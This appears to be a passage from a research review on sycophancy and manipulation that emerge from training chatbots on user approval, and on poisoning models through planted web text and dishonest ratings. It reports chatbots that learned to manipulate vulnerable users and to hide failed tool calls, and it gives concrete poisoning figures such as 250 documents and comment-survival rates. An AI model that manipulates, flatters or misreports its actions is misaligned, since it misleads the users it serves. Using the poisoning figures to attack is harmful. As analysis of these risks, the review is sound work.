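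Thumbs data can also give a small group more influence than its size suggests. Suppose that only the best-rated sixteenth of conversations count as thumbs-up, roughly as in the experiment. Once the chatbot manipulates the vulnerable users, their 0.90 ratings put all of their conversations in that sixteenth, so 2% of users supply 32% of the positive examples.

However, targeting increases the expected reward only if the chatbot can recognise vulnerable users. If q is the probability that a particular user is vulnerable, given everything the chatbot has read about them, manipulating them changes the expected reward by 0.30q − 0.40(1 − q), which is positive only when q is above 4/7, or about 57%. When 2% of users are vulnerable, a cue has to be about 65 times as common among them as among other users to raise q that far.

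The character descriptions in the experiment were cues of this strength, but real users seldom say that they are gullible. Williams and colleagues found that the cue could be arbitrary. In one follow-up, the vulnerable users differed only in preferring red to blue, and the chatbot learned to target people who liked red. In another, both groups opened with identical messages, and the chatbot had to tell them apart as they talked. It behaved harmfully with 75% of the vulnerable users and 20% of the others. But half the users in these follow-ups were vulnerable, and at that share a cue 1.4 times as common among vulnerable users as among others is enough. We can therefore infer little from these results about how well weak cues would work if only 2% of users were vulnerable.

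The study's main limitation is its simulated users. Real booking tools don't fail every time, and the risky-action setting assumed that users who took the harmful action would enjoy it and rate the chatbot higher. Williams and colleagues accept this and claim only that manipulation can emerge in plausible settings, without estimating how often it would. They did not test real users because of the cost and the ethical problems. They point to a study by Wen and colleagues, also from 2024, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about whether the models' answers to factual and coding questions were right.

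### Why safety training and judges helped only partly

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, one of which was to mix ordinary safety examples into every round of training. This did little in the therapy setting, even when those examples made up to three quarters of the data. A safety dataset teaches a model to behave well on the prompts in that dataset, and the chatbot could do that while still learning from its users that certain people liked encouragement.

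The other remedy was to have a second model, GPT-4o-mini, judge each conversation and discard the harmful ones before training. The researchers tried a plain instruction, a set of written principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used the rejected conversations as thumbs-down examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but the best version and the reasons for failure varied by setting.

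In the therapy and political settings, the judge caught most of the bad conversations. The ones that passed contained borderline encouragement, and training on them still made the chatbot consistently harmful. In the booking and risky-action settings, the judge missed many subtle attempts to steer the user. Filtering did stop the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot then learned to avoid the subject by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in this weather. This happened even though the researchers had told the judge that users could not see the tool's error messages and that hiding them was deceptive.

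Standard tests also failed to reveal the problem. The trained chatbots scored about the same as the original on tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores did not differ. Adding safety data improved some of the scores without removing the harmful behaviour. A general test rarely contains the cues that trigger a targeted behaviour, so to find it a developer would have to examine conversations like the ones used in training.

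Reading the model's reasoning is also an unreliable check. When Williams and colleagues had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning almost always presented its harmful advice as good for the user. The researchers compare this to motivated reasoning in people. They also caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determined its answer.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

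A few months later, real users encountered similar but milder behaviour. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and fresher data, and in some cases the memory feature seemed to make the sycophancy worse.

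Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone, and OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions, which it later called the wrong decision. The user trial could hardly have caught the problem, because it measured whether people liked the answers, and the new reward signal had trained the model to give answers people liked.

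OpenAI watched the results for two days. Late on Sunday, April 27, it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to refine its training and add guardrails. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) found that post relatively thin but quoted its central admission, that OpenAI had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

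In its fuller account of May 2, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, let problems of behaviour or personality block a release even when the numbers look good, give more weight to testers' impressions, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. In 2026, reducing sycophancy was still one of the aims of Project Lily, OpenAI's human review of chats.

This episode is good evidence that a large developer can train a model on approval, test it and still miss the effect on its behavior. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the thumbs data, because OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, several changes went out together, and nobody outside the company can retrain the model without the thumbs signal to compare.

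### How much do people reward agreement?

Meta found a similar weakness in its own users' feedback. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained small models to predict whether a user would give a reply a thumbs-up or continue the chat within ten minutes, but concluded that these predictions were unsuitable as a direct training target.

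People tend to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and good wishes are common, so a chatbot could raise its predicted score by flattering them. Nie and colleagues compare this to ChatGPT's problem with flattery. The predictors also scored long answers higher than clarifying questions, because users often ignore a useful question and reward the answer that follows it. These findings are valuable because they come from real users, but the team gives no figures for how much more a chatbot would flatter if they trained it on these scores.

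In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a newer study also from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) question how strongly people prefer agreement. They point out that agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophantic. They examined three public datasets of people's choices between chatbot replies, and used a language model to grade how far each reply agreed with the user and to judge whether the user's claim was valid. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable reply, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The remaining comparisons were ties.

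| Collection | Who chose | More agreeable reply preferred | Less agreeable reply preferred | Gap | Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the overall preference for agreement is weak and often appropriate, which counts against the simple claim that people teach models to flatter them. This conclusion seems too reassuring for Chatbot Arena, the collection closest to ordinary user feedback. The preference for agreement there was stronger for invalid moral and interpersonal claims (23.4 points) than for valid factual ones (14.2 points). It also rose from 7.8 points when the stakes were low to 16.3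 when they were high.

A weak preference can also have a large effect after training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. Let p be the share of a model's answers that agree with a user's false belief. Let M₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over those answers and M₀ the average over answers that don't agree, where r is the reward and β is the strength of the drift penalty. Under ideal training, the share of agreeing answers changes by

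p(1 − p)(M₁ − M₀) / (pM₁ + (1 − p)M₀)

So agreement with false beliefs increases exactly when M₁ is larger than M₀. If, for illustration, M₁ is three times M₀, agreement that starts at 20% rises to about 43%, but agreement that starts at 0.1% rises only to 0.3%. One round of training therefore barely increases a habit that is already rare. But if each round starts from the previous round's model and triples the odds again, 0.1% becomes about 42% after six rounds. This may help explain how a safety-trained Llama could change so much in the simulated-user experiments.

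The amount of optimisation also affects whether training makes agreement more common. Suppose that every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth scores 5. Corrections then score higher on average, 1 against 0.5. With a strong drift penalty (β = 10), training makes agreement rarer. With a weak one (β = 1), M₁ (for agreement) is about 15.7 and M₀ (for correction) about 2.7, so agreement becomes more common, because the flattering answers that score 5 gain more probability than the other agreeing answers lose. A developer could therefore see sycophancy fall in a trial with a strong penalty and rise in a full training run with a weaker one.

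In the HH-RLHF preference data, the more agreeable reply won about 59% of the comparisons that were not ties, which corresponds to a score difference of about 0.35 in a standard reward model. If the replies differed in no other way and β were 0.2, training would raise the share of agreeing answers from 20% to about 60%. Real replies differ in many other ways, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why a ten-point gap is too large to ignore. Shapira and colleagues found in their experiments that rewards often favoured agreement or correction, and that this shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration they tried.

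A chatbot can also become more agreeable without further training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. An earlier conversation with a different person also raised it, while a long analytical text lowered it slightly. This fits OpenAI's observation about ChatGPT's memory.

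### Training for an audience

Approval can come from an audience as well as from the person in the conversation. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts from real product descriptions, candidates' biographies and news articles. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, explained what they thought and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning message and, in a second version, also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

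The table shows how often GPT-4o found problems in the models' messages before training and after training that included the comments.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
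| Social media: encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, most of them only slightly. The study's best-known figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79%. If the model wrote one post for each of the 1,024 test articles, about 17 posts were misleading before training and 49 after. Llama's rate on the same task fell by more than a quarter.

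El and Zou's headline comparisons also need some care, because each combines results from different models. The first pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The 6.3% means that the trained model's pitch beat the original model's in about 56.3% of contests. The two figures come from different versions of Llama, and the version that gained 6.3% in sales had only 5.7% more deception. For elections, the 4.9% gain in votes comes from Llama, while the 22.3% rise in disinformation comes from a version of Qwen that gained 2.4% in votes.

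Still, the experiment shows how training a model to win approval can reward it for making things up. The simulated audience saw only the messages, so it could not check them against the sources. In one pitch, the trained model said that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description never mentioned. In a post about a bombing, it changed the death toll from 78 to 80. The users in the booking experiment likewise couldn't see that the tool had failed.

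Training also made Llama's sales pitches more appealing to real people, who chose the trained model's version in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. This doesn't show that they preferred the deceptive pitches, which were rare.

### How persuasive current systems are

Current AI systems can persuade people better than human experts can in text conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with an AI or a person who argued for it, and rated their agreement again. The AI systems moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people did and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, spent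 about eight hours preparing and stood to win up to £1,000.

The advantage came mainly from speed and volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had been practising against it. In the last experiment, AI raised more than three times as much in real donations for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did.

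These results do not show that training on conversation made the systems persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues compared finished commercial models with people, not models trained with and without conversational data, and they had told the models to persuade by providing information. Persuasion also differs from manipulation, since giving someone good reasons is a legitimate way to change their mind. The results matter here because a more persuasive system can do more harm if its training goes wrong. A system that learns from its users to pursue approval by any means may already be better at influencing them than any person they are likely to meet.

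### The case for user feedback

Developers still have good reasons to learn from their users. The feedback is free and plentiful, and it covers problems that no test designer thought of. OpenAI maintains that the thumbs signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In the WildChat studies, filtered reactions from real users also improved small models' answers. Paid raters can be manipulated too, although a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge it and so can't tailor its approach to that person.

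Nie and colleagues ran the largest test with real users. In week-long trials, seven of the eight versions that Meta released to the public increased engagement over the previous version. The largest gains were 8.8% in how widely people used the characters and 19.4% in how much they used them. But the versions were trained to increase engagement, which a chatbot could also do by flattering lonely people into staying longer. The team does not report whether users were better off.

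Supporters of user feedback mostly want to limit its influence. At Meta, judgements from trained annotators supplied the main reward. Predictions of whether users would give a thumbs-up or keep chatting only helped to rank candidate replies for the fine-tuning data. Nie and colleagues also limit how far they push any reward model. The twelfth version of their chatbot beat its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons according to a reward model trained on user traffic, but in only 43.7% according to one trained on internal conversations. The amount of engagement fell by 2.9%. They now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning that the chatbot is exploiting the reward model's errors.

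Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a user's false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops such agreement from increasing during training. In the example where M₁ is three times M₀, the penalty would be β ln 3, or about 1.1β. Using the smallest penalty changes the rest of the training as little as possible, but someone has to identify the false beliefs, and the penalty doesn't remove sycophancy the model had already learned by imitation.

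Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest changing the data instead, by collecting feedback from a more representative range of people and then rebalancing it so that it doesn't reward agreement in cases that call for correction. They also found a risk in replacing human raters with an AI judge. A small model trained with judges that emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained with judges that played those values down. They had deliberately picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

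None of these safeguards has been tested on the hardest case from the simulated-user experiments, a chatbot that manipulates 2% of users and treats the rest well. Rebalancing and penalties depend on someone recognising the bad replies, and the judge in the booking experiment often couldn't. Limiting the reward model's win rate would probably not help, because manipulating so few users barely changes the average. A more direct test would give a chatbot the same question from users who differ only in how dependent or trusting they seem, and check whether the advice changes.

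## Can outsiders steer a model through what they post or say to it?

In experiments, outsiders can change a model's behaviour by planting text in its training data or by rating its answers dishonestly. As few as 250 planted documents gave models of up to 13 billion parameters a hidden fault, and a few hundred dishonest ratings made a small model favour false claims in multiple-choice tests. Both effects are often much weaker after further training or when the model answers open-ended questions. None of the experiments targeted a chatbot in public use.

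### Why open conversation is exposed

Anyone can write a Reddit post, edit a Wikipedia article or fill a website with text, and a pretraining dataset of trillions of tokens is too large for people to read. A developer can train and check its paid annotators, but it usually knows nothing about the person who wrote a comment.

Koebler's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (2026) reports that companies selling peptides spammed a Reddit forum for "biohackers" to influence chatbots' answers. *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (AdNews, 2026) reports that a Reddit group about data poisoning attracted 46,000 followers in about its first seven months, and that misinformation groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state falsely that Donald Trump had died of rabies.

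AI search tools read web pages when they answer, so a false summary doesn't show that anyone has changed the model. Help Net Security's *Using Reddit to manipulate AI search results is surprisingly easy* (2026) describes a Cornell Tech study of AI research tools, in which 16.7% to 23.4% of the retrieved addresses led to user-generated content. When a tool retrieved a search result containing about 13 planted words, it mentioned a fictional product in 38% to 51% of its answers. The researchers altered the results inside a test system and posted nothing online. An attack of this kind ends when someone deletes the post, unlike one that changes the model's weights.

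Outsiders can influence a model's weights in two ways. They can plant their own text in pretraining data, which the model then learns to predict, or they can give a deployed chatbot dishonest feedback, which only influences which of the chatbot's own responses training reinforces. Feedback is easier to police because a developer can usually see which account gave each rating and compare it with that account's other ratings.

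### How much planted text a model needs

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) was the first study to plant text in pretraining data and then check whether the effects outlast post-training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 7 billion weights on about 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them planted, then turned the models into chatbots with ordinary fine-tuning and DPO.

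They tried to plant four faults. Three were backdoors, which take effect only when the prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. These made the model write gibberish, reveal private text from its prompt, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth needed no trigger and made the model prefer one product to another or repeat a factual error.

Every fault except compliance with harmful requests remained after post-training. The gibberish backdoor remained even when only 0.001% of the data was planted. Models with this backdoor wrote as well as clean ones when the trigger phrase was absent, so a developer who didn't know the phrase would probably miss the fault in ordinary testing.

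Large models still seemed hard to poison at these percentages, because 0.1% of a trillion tokens is a billion tokens. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on the percentage. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They gave larger models proportionally more clean text but always planted 100, 250 or 500 documents.

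The gibberish backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents and at none with 100. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no clear difference. The researchers also varied the amount of clean text at a fixed model size, and again it made no clear difference.

They found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, using a backdoor that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of planted examples, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

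### Why a fixed count is worse than a fixed share

If an attacker needed a fixed share of the training data, developers could make attacks harder just by collecting more text. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment averaged 1,680 tokens each, for a total of 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the 12 billion used to train the smallest model. The table shows how many documents an attacker would need in larger datasets if the requirement were that share, and if it were a fixed count.

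| Training data | Documents needed at a fixed share of 0.0035% | Documents needed at a fixed count |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (smallest model) | 250 | 250 |
| 260 billion tokens (largest model) | about 5,400 | 250 |
| 10 trillion tokens (hypothetical) | about 208,000 | 250 |

If an attack needs only a fixed number of poisoned documents, however large the training set, adding clean text offers no protection. Collecting more of the web may even help the attacker, because it brings in more pages that strangers can write on.

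The last row extrapolates to a dataset 38 times larger than any in the study. In its own account of the study, Anthropic warns that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also argues that the attacker's main problem has always been getting any text into the dataset, rather than the exact number of documents. The study did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

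Other attacks do seem to depend on the poisoned share of the training data. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used planted fine-tuning data to make models favour a target such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom. In one test, 2,000 planted examples in a set of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studies how much worse a model predicts clean text as the corrupted share of its training data grows. It finds that the damage depends on both the model's size and how far training has progressed.

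One possible explanation is that clean text counteracts some planted lessons but not others. If a trigger phrase appears nowhere else, clean text contains no contrary examples, however much of it the developer adds. But much of what a model reads about countries could weaken a planted liking for one of them. This is a guess that the experiments on planted comments fit only partly.

### Do public comments reach the training data?

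Planted text has no effect on the weights if the developer's cleaning removes it first. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimate how often a comment on somebody else's web page would survive. Their analysis, called HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(comment is captured) × P(page passes the filters)

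The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl for comment sections. They then replaced real comments with planted ones in their saved copies, not on live websites, and ran the pages through the tools that produced Dolma 3, a large open dataset. In the table, each probability after the first applies only to pages that passed the previous stage, and the last three stages before the overall figure make up the filtering step.

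| Stage | Share of remaining pages that pass |
|---|---|
| Page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| Comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% |
| Page passes simple rules on length, repetition and the like | 28.8% |
| Page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All stages together | 0.13% |

(The paper's introduction gives the overall figure as 0.15%.) The filters removed most pages, but not because they detected the planted comments. Of the pages with planted comments, 5.5% passed all the filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with their natural comments, a difference the researchers do not consider significant. They also examined online advertisements, which did not get through because the crawler did not save their text.

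At a rate of 0.13%, someone would have to try posting on roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the dataset. Graf and colleagues think automated posting could reach that many. They also note that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3 (0.067%). That comparison is loose because 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, while 0.067% is a share of the cleaned dataset. It also assumes that someone posts on every page that accepts comments.

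Combining the 0.13% with the threshold of 250 documents is also risky, because nobody has shown that 250 short comments are enough. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them would contain about 9,400 words, far less than the 420,000 tokens that Souly and colleagues planted. Souly and colleagues' documents also ended in long stretches of gibberish, which a quality filter might catch more easily than a comment in normal English.

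The estimate of 3.4% may be too high as well, because a page can display a comment section while the site blocks automated posts. And the results come from one set of filters, which commercial developers might not use.

### What planted comments do to a model

Graf and colleagues trained models on measured amounts of comment-like text that favoured one company or product over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then checked how often each model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring that company or product than to the same statement with the names swapped. Models trained without this text did so 51% to 57% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the text added to that rate, before and after fine-tuning on clean chat and safety examples.

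| Model size (weights) | 0.001% planted, before | 0.001% planted, after | 0.1% planted, before | 0.1% planted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +1.8 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +3.1 | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +4.2 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +1.5 | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +2.3 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Fine-tuning removed most of the bias, especially in the larger models. The remaining gaps of one to three points could be due to chance, since the test used only 20 new prompts for each pair of names. When the planted text looked like ordinary prose, without question and answer labels, the effect in the largest model disappeared after fine-tuning (−0.3 points).

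This is more reassuring than Zhang and colleagues' result, in which planted preferences outlasted post-training. Zhang and colleagues used larger models, with up to 7 billion weights, and trained them on more text, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. It is unclear whether the fading Graf and colleagues observed would also occur in a model the size of a commercial chatbot.

The figures before fine-tuning also give some support to the fixed count. At a planted share of 0.001%, the effect grew with model size, but larger models had also received more planted text. Graf and colleagues used about 40 training tokens per weight, so the 709-million-weight model received about 284,000 planted tokens at 0.001%, and the 65-million-weight model received about 260,000 at 0.01%. The planted text added 11.1 points in the larger model and 9.5 in the smaller one, although the shares differed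 tenfold. Other pairs of models match less closely, so this is only suggestive.

### Trolls among the users

Meta studied dishonest feedback while BlenderBot 3 was collecting conversations from the public. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, trained a small safety classifier on messages that simulated users had labelled as safe or unsafe. In the main test, half of the users were honest and half were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. The classifier's error rate rose from 4% to 31%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

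Their defences compare each user's labels with the predictions of a classifier trained on the rest of the data. A label that disagrees is suspicious, and a user with many such labels is more suspicious. One version combines the two signals:

score(x) = α f(x) + (1 − α) g(x)

Here f(x) is the probability that the classifier gives to the user's label for message x, g(x) is the average of f over the same user's other messages, and α sets the balance between them. Suppose that α is 0.5, the developer drops anything that scores below 0.5, and a label has an f of 0.6. If the user's other labels average 0.9, the score is 0.75 and the label stays. If they average 0.3, the score is 0.45 and the label goes. (These numbers are invented.)

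The table shows the final classifier's error rate. The trolls in the last column, whom the researchers call "gaslight" trolls, submitted only unsafe messages that were hard to recognise and labelled them all as safe.

| Defence | Honest users only | Half are ordinary trolls | Half are "gaslight" trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious messages | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
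| Remove both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Combined score | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Perfect removal of trolls' false labels | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Removing both suspicious users and suspicious messages undid most of the damage from ordinary trolls. Against gaslight trolls, all four of these defences made the classifier worse than it was with no defence. The training data had no correctly labelled examples of such messages, so the classifier had little basis for identifying the false labels. When it removed suspicious messages, only 29% of those it flagged came from the trolls.

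The experiment was small, with about 200 training messages from around 20 simulated users, and trolls would probably make up much less than half of a public chatbot's users. Still, crowdworkers judged 31% of real users' messages to BlenderBot 3 to be poor quality, and 42% of those, or about 13% of all messages, to be rude or inappropriate. In these conversations, too, judging a message together with the same user's other messages identified bad ones better than judging it alone.

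Removing unreliable raters can change what a model learns even if nobody is trolling. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that leaving out raters who answered inconsistently reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They argue that many such answers don't express a real preference. A developer may therefore have good reason to drop these raters, but choosing whom to drop partly decides what the model will treat as harmful.

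### Planting false claims through ratings

The trolls in Meta's experiment wrote messages as well as labels. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether a user could teach a model something false only by writing prompts and rating its answers. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 rated answers, a tenth from a simulated attacker and the rest from an ordinary feedback dataset.

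In a multiple-choice test, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal 5% of the time before training and 51% or 65% of the time afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. Scores on a general test of knowledge hardly changed, so a developer who checked only overall ability would not notice the attack.

As with planted documents, the number of dishonest ratings mattered more than their share. With 100 dishonest ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the dishonest ratings all push the model in one direction, while ordinary ratings concern other subjects and do little to cancel them.

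The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. At the standard amount of feedback, it went back to its original answers about the invented animal and the financial news. In a preliminary test where 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were dishonest, it gave false answers 16% of the time. Insecure code was an exception and appeared in 60% of open answers at the standard amount of feedback. The researchers think it is easier to make a model favour something it can already write than to make it contradict what it has already learned.

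The training method also made a difference. Most of the experiments used KTO, the method from the simulated-user experiments on manipulation. With DPO, the reported effect was far smaller, at 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open answers, although Hillel and colleagues call it comparable to the KTO results.

Theoretical evidence also suggests that such attacks are harder than the multiple-choice results imply. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof by Nika and colleagues (2025) that misleading a model trained on a fixed set of preferences may take a large amount of planted data. The findings can both be right if changing one answer takes much less data than changing a model's general behaviour. The 2026 paper also notes that little work has been done on defending this kind of training against people who deliberately reverse ratings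 to produce a chosen behaviour, and it proposes some defences.

### How well the defences work

Rewriting web text before training removes some planted material. When Graf and colleagues ran their planted text through a model that rewrites web pages, the signal from gibberish disappeared, but about two thirds of the false or biased claims remained. This is to be expected, since a good rewrite preserves the text's claims.

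They also suggest several defences they did not test. Developers could remove comments before training or filter them separately from the main article, trust pages less if anyone can post on them without an account, and compare copies of a page from different dates to find comments that suddenly appear. Website owners could require accounts and limit how fast people post. Removing every comment would close this route, but it would throw away the conversation that makes some of these pages useful for training. Filters for toxic text are unlikely to help, because a polite recommendation of one aircraft maker is not toxic.

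Anthropic argues that defenders have an advantage because the attacker must choose the planted text first, while the developer can inspect both the data and the finished model afterwards. *Phantom Transfer* is evidence against relying on inspection of the data. Its planted examples look like ordinary short answers to ordinary questions, and the effect survived all 11 data-level defences that Draganov and colleagues tried. In one defence, a language model that had been told exactly how the attack worked removed suspicious examples, and in another, a language model paraphrased every answer. None of the 11 scored the examples with persona vectors, which might work better.

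This attack is a more realistic threat to a company that fine-tunes on a dataset from an untrusted supplier than to one that trains on forum posts. In most of the experiments, every example was planted, and a few commenters could not control that much of a dataset. Inspecting the trained model worked better than inspecting the data. Auditing the trained models by questioning them sometimes revealed a problem, but this worked less well when the planted preference appeared only after a trigger.
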